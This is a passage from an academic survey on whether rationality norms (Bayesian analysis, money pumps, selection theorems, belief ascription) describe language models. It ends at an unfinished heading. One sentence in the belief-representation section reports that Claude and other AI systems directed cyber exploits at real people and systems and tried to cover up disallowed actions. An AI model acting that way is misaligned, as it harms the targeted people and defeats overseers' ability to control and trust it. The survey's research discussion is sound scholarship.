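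Models from 2026 make few mistakes on such short problems. In a letter-counting test reported in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models answered 80.3% of the questions correctly without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of reasoning, and two Claude models were always right either way. When a model makes no mistakes on a test, we can't use the results to tell whether its mistakes favour probable answers.

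Models do make mistakes on longer counts. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas. Every model whose limit they could measure eventually lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Claude Fable 5 was right at nearly every length up to 317, so any gap like the one GPT-4 showed between 30 and 29 must be small. Beyond their limits, models often gave round numbers.

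Dai and Fan's result is what the derivation implies, although they weren't testing its prediction about probable answers. The prior is irrelevant while the count is precise, but once the count fails, the model falls back on numbers that are common in text. The derivation doesn't cover all of the errors, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 wrong answers past its limit, and a preference for round numbers can't explain an answer that is 100 too low but has the correct last digit. Across 77 models that could run with or without extra reasoning, the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

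An ideal counter would have no limit, so the failure is a clue to the mechanism. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes don't help because the items are identical, so the model can't tell which one a note refers to. They also found that in six open models, activity in the early layers still rose with the true count past the limit, but the later layers did not turn it into a correct answer. This illustrates how rational analysis can identify a problem for researchers who study mechanisms.

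### Symbols in the problem and symbols in the mind

Probability theory is not the only formal theory that might describe the problem without describing the process. For decades, philosophers and psychologists have argued about whether the mind works by manipulating symbols according to rules, as logic and grammar do. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave a famous argument that it does:

1. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs".
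2. A system that builds thoughts from symbols has this ability automatically, because both sentences use the same parts and the same rule of combination.
3. The neural networks of the time did not have it, except by luck or special design.
4. So those networks are not good models of the mind, and symbolic systems are.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that the third step no longer supports the conclusion. Language models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training. For example, one wrote a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. Even for GPT-2, an early model, about 67% of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. If a network can do this without built-in symbols, people's ability to do it isn't good evidence that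 their minds contain symbols.

This leaves open whether minds, or even language models, have symbols. A network could have learned to implement a symbolic system, as a computer chip implements arithmetic with voltages. Griffiths and colleagues accept this possibility, and think the truth is probably somewhere between full implementation and no symbols at all. The evidence from circuits is mixed. Researchers have found components that copy a word from earlier in a text almost regardless of what the word is, as a rule with a variable would. But a well-known circuit that identifies who received a drink from John stops working after small changes to the sentence's grammar.

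Griffiths and colleagues use symbolic theories to describe the problem a network solves, which is called the computational level. Their reason is that networks acquired these abilities only by training on data that symbolic systems had generated, including natural language, computer code and mathematics. The networks therefore learned to approximate those systems, whatever process they run. So someone who invokes modus ponens may mean either that it defines the right answer about the wet ground or that the reasoner applies it as a step. People often mistake evidence for the first claim for evidence for the second.

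Symbolic descriptions can also fit wrong answers. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) examines two open reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule for transforming a grid. The researchers found short programs that reproduced a large fraction of the models' mistakes. Many errors were therefore systematic, as if the model had applied the wrong rule.

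### Explanation or redescription

A critic might object that the theory only redescribes the task. If the problem is counting and the ideal solution is the correct count, then the theory implies that a good counter counts correctly, which is obvious without it.

The objection works against many uses of rational analysis, but not against the cipher results, where the theory predicted errors and their direction. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 could decode rot-13 would have had no reason to expect "changed" in place of "chanted". McCoy and colleagues compare this to back pain. The human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, but people now use it to stand upright, so its original function explains problems that its present function does not.

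The explanation does not specify the mechanism. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) recommends finding out which features are necessary for a behaviour by comparing models that differ in one respect. For the counting results, a researcher could train two otherwise identical models, one on text in which 29 is as common as 30. If the gap in results between the two numbers disappeared only in that model, the frequency of the numbers would be the cause of the gap rather than a mere correlate.

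### Whether any behaviour counts as rational

A more serious worry is that, for almost any answer, a theorist can choose a prior that makes it the best one, so the theory would not predict which answer a model will give. If GPT-4 had answered "charmed" instead, someone could have said that its prior favoured "charmed".

McCoy and colleagues avoided this by measuring probabilities separately, so they could not adjust them afterwards to fit GPT-4's mistakes. They used GPT-2 to estimate how probable each answer was, and counted how often each cipher or type of Pig Latin occurred in large collections of web text.

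The other safeguard is to require one prior to fit many cases, and there is now direct evidence that this requirement is restrictive. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) studied people playing a number game. A hidden program generates some numbers from 1 to 100, and the player judges which others it might generate. The standard Bayesian model considers 5,084 hypotheses, such as "even numbers" or "numbers from 50 to 60". It assumes that the program picks at random from the numbers a hypothesis allows, so a hypothesis that fits gets more credit if it allows fewer numbers.

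Suppose the program produces 66 and 78. The numbers up to 100 include 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers, so the likelihoods are (1/16)² and (1/50)², and "multiples of 6" gets about ten times as much support as "even numbers". The Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. Most people miss that both numbers are multiples of 6 and answer as if the rule were something simpler, such as "even numbers".

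Lake and colleagues then used a computer to find the prior over the 5,084 hypotheses that best fitted people's answers to 178 sets of numbers, and tested it on 51 new sets. The correlation with people's judgements was 0.67, hardly better than the original model's 0.66. So no prior fits people's behaviour if the hypotheses and the likelihood stay fixed. When they also let the likelihood of each hypothesis take any form, which required over half a million adjustable numbers, the correlation rose to 0.78. The critic is right about theories with that much freedom.

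Their own solution was to train a neural network on 100,000 artificial games generated from the Bayesian model until it closely imitated that model, and then train it further on people's answers. The correlation rose to 0.81. A network trained only on people's answers reached 0.54, so starting from the Bayesian model helped even though people don't follow it exactly.

After the first stage, the network's predictions on new sets had a correlation of 0.997 with those of the Bayesian model, although no one had programmed it to add up probabilities over hypotheses. This supports the claim that a formal theory can describe what a network does even if no one built the theory into it. But this is an easy case because the researchers generated all of the training data from the theory. Internet text has no such single source, and the researchers were trying to explain people, not language models.

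### Rationality or the training objective

Even if the prediction about probable answers is good, it isn't clear that it comes from a theory of rationality. Bayes' rule holds for any consistent set of probabilities, including those of a badly trained model, so it can't by itself imply that GPT-4 will confuse "chanted" with "changed". The prediction also depends on assuming that the model learned the statistics of text and that its likelihoods are noisy. McCoy and colleagues themselves say that any system that models the distribution of text would probably show the same sensitivity to probability. Someone who thinks training explains everything could accept all of the results.

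However, working out what the training objective rewards requires probability theory. Suppose that among the cases a network can't tell apart, "changed" is correct 85% of the time and "chanted" 15%. If the network gives "changed" a probability of 0.85, its average penalty is about 0.42. The penalty rises to 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and to 0.70 for an overconfident 0.99. For text prediction, the penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies, which are also the probabilities a Bayesian with the same information would consider rational.

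The formal derivation also predicts more than the informal idea that models do better at familiar things. The informal idea implies that a familiar question should help about as much as a familiar answer. McCoy and colleagues expected the answer to matter more, because the prior over answers has an effect whenever the model is uncertain, while an unfamiliar input is a problem only if the model needs experience with that particular input. The probability of the input made little or no difference for most of the tasks they examined, but it made a large difference when the task was to give a public figure's birthday, which can't be worked out from the name.

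"Changed" is still a poor answer for anyone who wants the message decoded, because they will judge it by the rules of the cipher. GPT-4's answer may be the best guess from an imprecise internal estimate, just as a person reading a smudged letter does well to guess the more common word, but the ciphertext itself was legible. Whether the model reasoned well depends on which problem the evaluator has in mind, and rational analysis doesn't determine which problem that should be.

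Reasoning models make this choice harder, because developers have trained them on more than one problem. McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's better scores to its training in reasoning, and attribute its remaining sensitivity to probability to its training in text prediction. This is plausible, but a theorist who can appeal to two objectives can explain either a large effect or a small one. Nobody has yet derived how much weight each kind of training should have. For now the method can predict that an improbable message will be harder to decode than a probable one, but not whether the difference in accuracy will be 38 percentage points, as it was for GPT-4, or too small to notice.

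## The view that competence requires rational structure

Another approach starts from how well a system performs, rather than from a particular training objective as rational analysis does. Its supporters argue that anything that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must have certain features that formal theories describe, even if nobody designed it to have them. If they are right, we could infer something about a language model's internal structure or future choices just from its competence. The oldest argument of this kind is about preferences, and more recent ones are about knowledge of the world.

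### The academic and the dean

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells an example from 1955. A dean can offer an academic three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth more to them than $500. But they prefer C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

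The academic starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to replace it with C, another $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. The academic now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump.

An academic who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid the loss. They would foresee that once they held B they would pay to get A back, so they would stop at C. Gustafsson therefore describes a sequence that also works on people who plan ahead:

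1. The dean offers to end the negotiation at once if the academic pays $20 to keep A.
2. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B for free, and accepting it ends the negotiation.
3. If the academic refuses again, the dean offers C for free. An academic who turns this down too keeps A and pays nothing.

The academic works backwards. At step 3 they would take C, because they prefer it to A. Refusing B at step 2 would therefore get them C, so they would take B. Refusing to pay at step 1 would get them B, and they prefer A to B even after paying $20. So they pay $20 for a contract they could have kept for nothing.

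Preferences that go round in a circle violate one of the axioms of expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences match some expected utility calculation if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
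- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still does so when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

Gustafsson argues that there are money pumps for agents who violate any of the first three axioms, and something close to one for continuity. He is asking what rationality requires, but some writers on AI safety use similar arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens with the question of why an AI would maximise expected utility, since it has no reason to care what is popular in universities. The usual answer is that an agent that doesn't can lose things it values for nothing in return, and that a highly capable agent would not let this happen.

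### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) reviews the results that people cite for this prediction and objects that no theorem supports it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms to expected utility but doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve a sure loss, but they restrict an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that if a policy doesn't maximise expected utility for any suitable set of probabilities, some other policy does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

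Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to, because having no preference between two options doesn't always mean being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function can represent this gap in their preferences, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the extra dollar would make them choose the egg.

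Such people could be caught in a money pump. The owner of the egg swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. Thornley suggests they avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one they turned down earlier. They can then swap the egg for the album, but won't accept the egg minus a dollar afterward. Thornley shows that this policy protects against every pump of this kind. It also never requires them to act against their preferences, as long as those preferences are not circular and they can see which offers are coming.

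Gustafsson criticises plans that depend on past options in this way. When the second swap comes up, the original egg is no longer available, so letting it affect the decision is like committing the sunk cost fallacy. This may be a fair objection to the policy's rationality, but it matters less for predicting what an AI will do. If an AI follows the policy and never loses anything, its developers have no losses to train away.

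A better reply is that agents with gaps are missing out on gains. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, treat such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Their example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and get these utilities from three toppings:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

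John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Suppose they sign a contract under which each sometimes gives up his veto. The contract moves ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and another ten from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy is as likely as before, pepperoni gains ten points from mushroom, and each man's expected utility rises by 0.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to commit to more complete ones. They admit that the argument isn't fully rigorous. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they need to agree about which trades are likely.

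Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replied by proving that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid every plan that is worse than an available alternative, even when it is uncertain about outcomes, by following a rule similar to Thornley's. He also asked whether following the rule gradually fills in the gaps. He compared the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule is walking towards the water, its destination is predictable, but its choice was still arbitrary. For agents that meet choices they hadn't foreseen, he proved that no gaps get filled unless new options appear, and that even then there is a permanent limit on the filling. A critic in the discussion of Petersen's article objected that the agent still settles its preferences, only earlier, when it picks a plan. The two sides largely agree about what the agent will do after that,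 but disagree about whether to call it a preference.

The prediction also faces a problem when preferences have no gaps. *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game in which the player can pass and get nothing, or name a whole number. A player who names the hidden number loses, and one who names any other number wins. Winning is better than passing and passing is better than losing, so there are no gaps. No other strategy is sure to do at least as well as passing, because any number might be the hidden one. But passing can't maximise expected utility. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, the player can name a number whose probability of being the hidden one is below one in two million. Such a number must exist, because there are infinitely many whole numbers and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A reader objected that someone who refuses a bet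 at any odds is passing up money. That seems right, but the objection assumes that the player should consider the odds, and the theorem was supposed to show why.

The money pump arguments give an agent a good reason to avoid circular preferences and a weaker reason to fill in gaps in its preferences. They don't show that every competent system must maximise expected utility. They also assume that the system has preferences, as a commenter on Thornley's article pointed out. That is a large assumption to make about a language model, which may have learned only to continue text.

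### Recovering a world model from choices

A selection theorem is a proof that any system that performs well enough on a class of tasks must have a certain structure. It assumes only that the system succeeds, which people can measure, and not that the system is rational. Such theorems bear on the dispute over whether intelligence is more like momentum or fitness, because they would show that very different systems share something simple.

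An early example is the Good Regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often summarise it as a proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that it establishes much less. Under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, and Conant and Ashby count this fixed set of responses as a model. But the regulator might respond to every state with the same action. For example, if constant heating were best for a house, a heater that is always on would count as a model of the house, even though nobody could learn anything about the house from it.

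Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, set out to prove something stronger. By a world model they mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities of moving between states never change;
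- the agent receives a goal and responds to each situation with a definite action.

A goal can be a series of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The number of steps is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer to do it. The agent can be imperfect. If its failure rate is δ, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time.

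The proof uses the agent's choices between alternatives to infer what the environment is like. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times, and each push has a 0.5 chance of opening it. The goal is for the door to open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times, and the robot's first action commits it to one of these. A competent robot will commit to "more than 30", which is almost certain to happen. If the threshold is 70, it will commit to "at most 70". As the threshold rises from 0 to 100, a perfect robot switches from "more than" to "at most" at about 50. An observer who knows only where it switches can conclude that the door opens on about half the pushes.

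An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, so there is some error in the estimate. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075, so the estimate must be between about 0.425 and 0.575. An agent that does much worse can still have an accurate world model if its goals are long enough. For example, with a failure rate of 0.9, the bound is the same at a depth of 901.

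The bound is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound allows an error of nearly 0.005 in the first example, so an agent could be competent without its choices revealing whether the event is possible. That makes sense, because events this rare make little difference to most plans.

Real agents rarely have a guaranteed success rate on every goal. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method's estimates were still good on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

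An agent with only immediate goals, by contrast, needs to know only which action is most likely to work. Suppose a robot has to open a door in one step by pressing one of two buttons. Its best choice is the same whether the buttons' probabilities of working are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at immediate goals but has no competence at longer ones, nobody can recover any information about the size of a transition probability from its choices.

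### Bets on what will happen next

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi 2026) removes several of these restrictions. Its agents can choose at random, as language models do when software samples their tokens. They only need to do well on average over some set of tests, and they may not be able to see everything that matters.

The proofs rely on a simple fact about bets. Suppose an agent has to bet for or against some event, and the better bet wins with probability ½ + m, so that the worse one wins with probability ½ − m. The margin, m, is how far the event is from a coin flip. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its chance of winning is:

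(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

The best possible chance is ½ + m. Regret is the fraction of this that the agent gives up:

δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

With a margin of 0.25, the better bet wins 75% of the time, and an agent's regret is two-thirds of the probability that it makes the wrong bet. An agent whose regret is at most 0.1 can therefore make the wrong bet at most 15% of the time. With a margin of 0.01, even an agent that always makes the wrong bet has a regret of only about 0.04. Low regret therefore shows that an agent can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but not that it has an opinion about events that are close to coin flips.

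When the agent can see the whole environment, these bets lead to a result like that of Richens and colleagues, except that it limits the world model's average error instead of every error. When part of the environment is hidden, a bet for or against an event shows only whether its probability is above or below one half. Nayebi gets a more precise estimate by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the bet to a 60% lottery but a 70% lottery to the bet treats the event as 60% to 70% likely. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05.

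Hidden states also make memory necessary. Suppose a robot sees a closed drawer. If it earlier saw someone put keys in, there is a 0.75 chance they are there now. If it saw someone take keys out, the chance is 0.25. The drawer looks the same in both cases. A robot whose memory is also the same in both will bet the same way, and any bet that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Its average regret over the two cases is one-third, and it can reduce this only by remembering something that distinguishes them.

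Nayebi calls this "belief-like memory." The ideal version is a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states that a perfect predictor would have after everything it has observed. A belief state would be enough for the robot to bet well, but the theorem requires only that its memory differ where the right confident bets differ. The robot could store a single bit for "keys in" or "keys out" and never calculate a probability. Researchers have found something closer to true belief states inside small transformers, but that evidence comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

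### How far language models fit the assumptions

The theorem about goals fits text prediction poorly. During training, the model's predictions don't affect which token comes next. If we count each prediction as a goal, it is an immediate one, for which an agent needs no world model. However, because the training penalty favours accurate probabilities, text prediction is closer to Nayebi's lotteries than to the choice between two buttons. A model that predicts text well must contain accurate information about how text continues, almost by definition. This doesn't establish whether it also has a model of the things the text describes.

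The argument about memory carries over better. Suppose two prompts end with the question "Is the ground wet?", but only one begins by stating that it is raining. If the network's activity at the last token were the same for both, it would give "yes" the same probability in both and do badly on at least one. A model that answers both correctly must therefore carry some trace of the opening statement to the point where it answers. But that trace could concern the words in the prompt rather than the weather, and the argument doesn't show that the model applies modus ponens to it.

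A model that holds a conversation or works as an agent pursues goals with many steps. But it can't see what the user is thinking, and an offended user may never go back to their earlier mood, so the assumptions of Richens and colleagues fail. Nayebi's results allow for hidden states, but someone has to specify a set of tests and measure the model's regret on them. Writing proofs for Lean fits Richens and colleagues' theorem better in some ways, because the checker's rules never change and the model can see everything it has written. But the theorem assumes a finite environment in which an agent can return to any earlier state and try again, and proof writing doesn't meet that condition.

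Even where the assumptions hold, the theorems are about information that an observer can recover from an agent's choices. An observer could use a table listing the best action for every goal and situation to work out how often the sticky door opens, even though the table neither contains that number nor calculates it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its world model, or whether it plans with it. A table that covered every situation a language model meets would be impossibly large, so a real network must use some shorter method. The network's limited size, not the theorem, is therefore a reason to expect internal structure. Researchers have to intervene on the network's activity to find out what that structure is.

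The theorems also apply only to the distinctions that the tasks test. Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between situations if no goal depends on the difference. If nothing in a model's training or evaluation depends on whether a conditional with a false first part is true, the model's competence gives us no reason to expect any particular answer about the blue car. The same is true of arguments in nonsense words. Selection theorems therefore apply to a new task only if it depends on a distinction that the old tasks also required. In that case the model must have the relevant information, though it may fail to use it.

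They also do not cover everything that people might mean by understanding the world. Nayebi proves that an agent could know exactly what each action is likely to cause and still not know what would have happened under a different action. For example, it might know that a door opens half the time when someone pushes it and half the time when someone pulls it, but not know whether a door that just opened with a push would also have opened with a pull. People ask that kind of question when they assign blame.

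Having a world model also falls far short of being fully rational. The academic with circular preferences may know precisely what each contract pays and what the dean will offer next. Similarly, a language model could contain accurate information about the consequences of its actions while stating inconsistent probabilities, or changing its preferences when a user rewords the question. Richens and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about rationality, and they note that current systems don't satisfy the usual axioms. Their agent receives each goal from outside, so the theorem doesn't require its goals to be consistent with one another.

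In their main theorem, the recovered probabilities are close to the true ones because an agent with a badly mistaken picture of the environment would fail too often. They also describe a version for agents that may be mistaken, which assumes that the agent would do nearly as well as possible if its picture of the environment were true. The same method then recovers that picture, including its errors. This is closer to finding out what the agent believes, but it brings back an assumption about rationality, because an observer can infer a mistaken belief from an agent's choices only by assuming that the choices make sense given that belief.

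## The view that ascribing beliefs to a model requires norms of rationality

Recovering an agent's mistaken world model requires assuming that its choices make sense. In the 1970s several philosophers argued that ascribing any belief requires this assumption, because we find out what people believe by choosing the account of them that makes most of their words and actions reasonable. If they were right, ascribing beliefs requires a theory of what is reasonable, and more data about the person can't replace it.

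### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson named this project "radical interpretation" in 1973. A year later, David Lewis restated it with an imaginary man called Karl, whose beliefs, desires and language the interpreter does not know. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while Lewis's can use every physical fact about Karl.

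Suppose Karl looks out at dark clouds and takes an umbrella. At least three accounts fit what he did:

- He thinks rain is likely and wants to stay dry.
- He thinks rain is unlikely. He loves getting wet but is also fond of his umbrella, so he leaves it at home only when he expects rain.
- He is sure it will stay dry, has no other use for an umbrella, and takes it anyway.

Under expected utility theory, the same action can be evidence for opposite beliefs, depending on what the agent wants. If carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to Karl, getting wet 0 and walking dry without it 10, he should take it when his credence in rain is above 0.5. If the values of getting wet and walking dry without it are swapped, he should take it when his credence is below 0.5.

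The interpreter needs rules to choose between the accounts. One is that people do what makes sense given their own beliefs and desires, which rules out the third account. Another is that people mostly believe what their evidence supports, which rules out the second account, because dark clouds are evidence of rain. Philosophers call the second kind of rule a principle of charity, and Lewis's version of the project includes both rules. The interpreter would still need them after watching Karl for longer, since a strange enough set of desires can explain anything he does next. Even with a brain scan, the interpreter would have to decide which brain state is the belief that it will rain.

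The same problem arises in interpreting words. If Karl says "it's dry" in a downpour, he may be mistaken, or he may use "dry" to mean wet. An interpreter who allows that Karl could be wrong about everything can translate his words in any way.

Daniel Dennett called his version of this view the "intentional stance" and applied it to machines as well as people. He proposed treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts a chess computer's moves, there is no further question about whether the computer really has beliefs. Chalmers notes that approaches based only on behaviour have gradually lost support among philosophers.

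### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants to interpret AI systems using everything researchers can know about their computations, including the weights, the internal activity and the inputs. He proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and levels of confidence. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or the moon is cheese, and infinitely many other things of that kind. A useful log would cover only the thoughts active at the time.

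Most existing tools provide less than this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a method for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. But a list of concepts doesn't distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". Even the full proposition doesn't reveal the system's attitude towards it, since a system that represents a war might be predicting it or trying to start it.

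Chalmers relies on rationality at one point, where he holds that a system that wants something will take actions it believes will bring it about. He thinks this is "plausibly constitutive" of believing and wanting. If the log showed a goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that the queen move would lose, but the program then made that move, we would suspect an error in the log. He does not require a system's credences to obey the probability rules, and he expects that AI psychology may differ from ours in other ways.

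This principle rules out only the third account of Karl. To rule out the second, Chalmers would need something else, and he discusses two candidates from existing theories of mental content. One is information, meaning what a state correlates with. For example, if something in Karl's brain becomes active when he sees signs of rain, it may represent rain. The other is use, meaning what the state causes. Chalmers reports that few philosophers now expect either to be enough on its own.

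### Four criteria for a belief inside a network

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain why the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work well for models. For example, an experimenter can pay someone $1 − (1 − x)² if a statement is true and $1 − x² if it is false, where x is the credence the person reports. Someone whose real credence is 0.8 expects 84 cents from reporting 0.8 but 80 cents from reporting 1, so they do better by reporting honestly. A model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it.

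They also argued that there was little behaviour to interpret, because models didn't make long-term plans or act in the world, but this has changed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators now have plenty of actions to explain, but they still have to work out the goals behind them.

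Researchers can also read and change every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal marker of truth, something that the model attaches to a statement and then uses to decide what to write. They give four criteria for counting such a marker as a belief, which come roughly to this:

- **Accuracy:** the marker mostly matches the truth.
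- **Coherence:** its values for related statements fit together.
- **Uniformity:** the same marker works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the marker when it produces text.

A marker can meet each of the four conditions to a greater or lesser degree. The better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may contain nothing that meets them well. Accuracy plays much the same role as charity does for Karl, because a researcher who uses it assumes that the model is mostly right about things people can check. Only coherence comes directly from a formal theory.

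The criteria are useful because a probe can easily detect something other than truth. If the true statements in a test are also more familiar than the false ones, a probe that detects familiarity would look accurate. It would probably fail on coherence, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have about equally familiar subject matter, and it might fail on uniformity when the subject changed.

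### Credences from "yes" and "no"

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, get a credence from the model's answers instead. A high probability for a token means only that it is likely to come next, not that any statement is true. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, such as "yes" and "sure". They do the same for every way of disagreeing, and define the credence as:

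cr(p) = agree(p) / (agree(p) + disagree(p))

Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 0.48 to replies that agree that it is raining and 0.12 to replies that disagree. The remaining 0.40 goes to other replies, such as a refusal to discuss the weather, which the formula excludes. The model's credence in rain is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8. Researchers can approximate this using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

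The credence in "it is not raining" is measured with a separate question, so the definition doesn't require it to be 0.2. If the model is equally likely to agree and disagree, the credence is 0.5. Hofweber and colleagues regard the rule that credences in a statement and its negation should sum to 1 as a norm, so a model that breaks it still has credences, but incoherent ones. They acknowledge that the method gives the wrong result for a model that lies.

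Hofweber and colleagues then ask which models coherence norms apply to. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant makes a mistake, while someone who only imagines it does not. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state serves its function if it improves the predictions, whether or not it is true. They conclude that such a model has no beliefs and that coherence norms do not apply to it. Its training text is full of contradictions, so learning the text well may even require incoherence. But if developers then reward truthful answers, the model's states can acquire the function of being true. In that case, the argument that coherent credences are more accurate applies to the model as it does to people.

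Herrmann and Levinstein would reject the first half of this, because they think it is a mistake to infer how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded having offspring, and people came to track the truth about many things because that helped them do so. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, a marker that tracks truth and affects the output can count as a belief even if it developed only because it improved text prediction.

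Hofweber and colleagues suggest that training a model on text chosen for its truth could give it beliefs, but that training it on text that merely happened to be true would not. Coherence norms could then apply to one model and not to another with identical weights. Both models would give the same answers, so knowing which one the norms apply to wouldn't help anyone predict what they will do, and on this account the norms are for evaluating models.

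Even the evaluation is hard, because a model fine-tuned to be truthful has usually also learned from contradictory text. If its credences are incoherent, it may be reasoning badly or reproducing its data faithfully. To separate these, the same researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could measure, and found that the model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text. They take this mostly as a sign that rational norms have an effect, but we would also expect it from a model that had simply learned its data.

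### Readings of 0.8 and 0.5

If a probe inside a model reads 0.8 for "it is raining" and 0.5 for "it is not raining", the accounts lead to different conclusions.

A follower of Davidson or Dennett would first look for a more charitable interpretation. The probe might handle the word "not" badly, or the model might take the second sentence to be about another place. If the model's advice about clothing and travel made sense for a credence of about 0.65, the interpreter would ascribe 0.65 and conclude that the probe was wrong.

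Chalmers could record both numbers, because his principle connects beliefs to actions and does not require 0.8 and 0.5 to sum to 1. He would want to know whether changing the activity that produces the readings changes what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein would count the readings against the probe's marker on coherence, but one incoherent pair wouldn't be decisive. They could still treat the marker as something like a belief if it were accurate across many subjects and the model clearly used it. If the model didn't use it either, they would have little reason to do so.

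Hofweber and colleagues define credence by the model's answers, so on their view the probe alone would not establish the model's credences. If the answers gave the same two numbers, a model fine-tuned for truthfulness would be irrational, because moving to 0.65 and 0.35 would reduce its total squared error from 0.29 to 0.245 if it rains and from 0.89 to 0.845 if it doesn't. A model trained only on text could have the same numbers without being irrational, because the norm doesn't apply to it.

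### Whether the method assumes its own result

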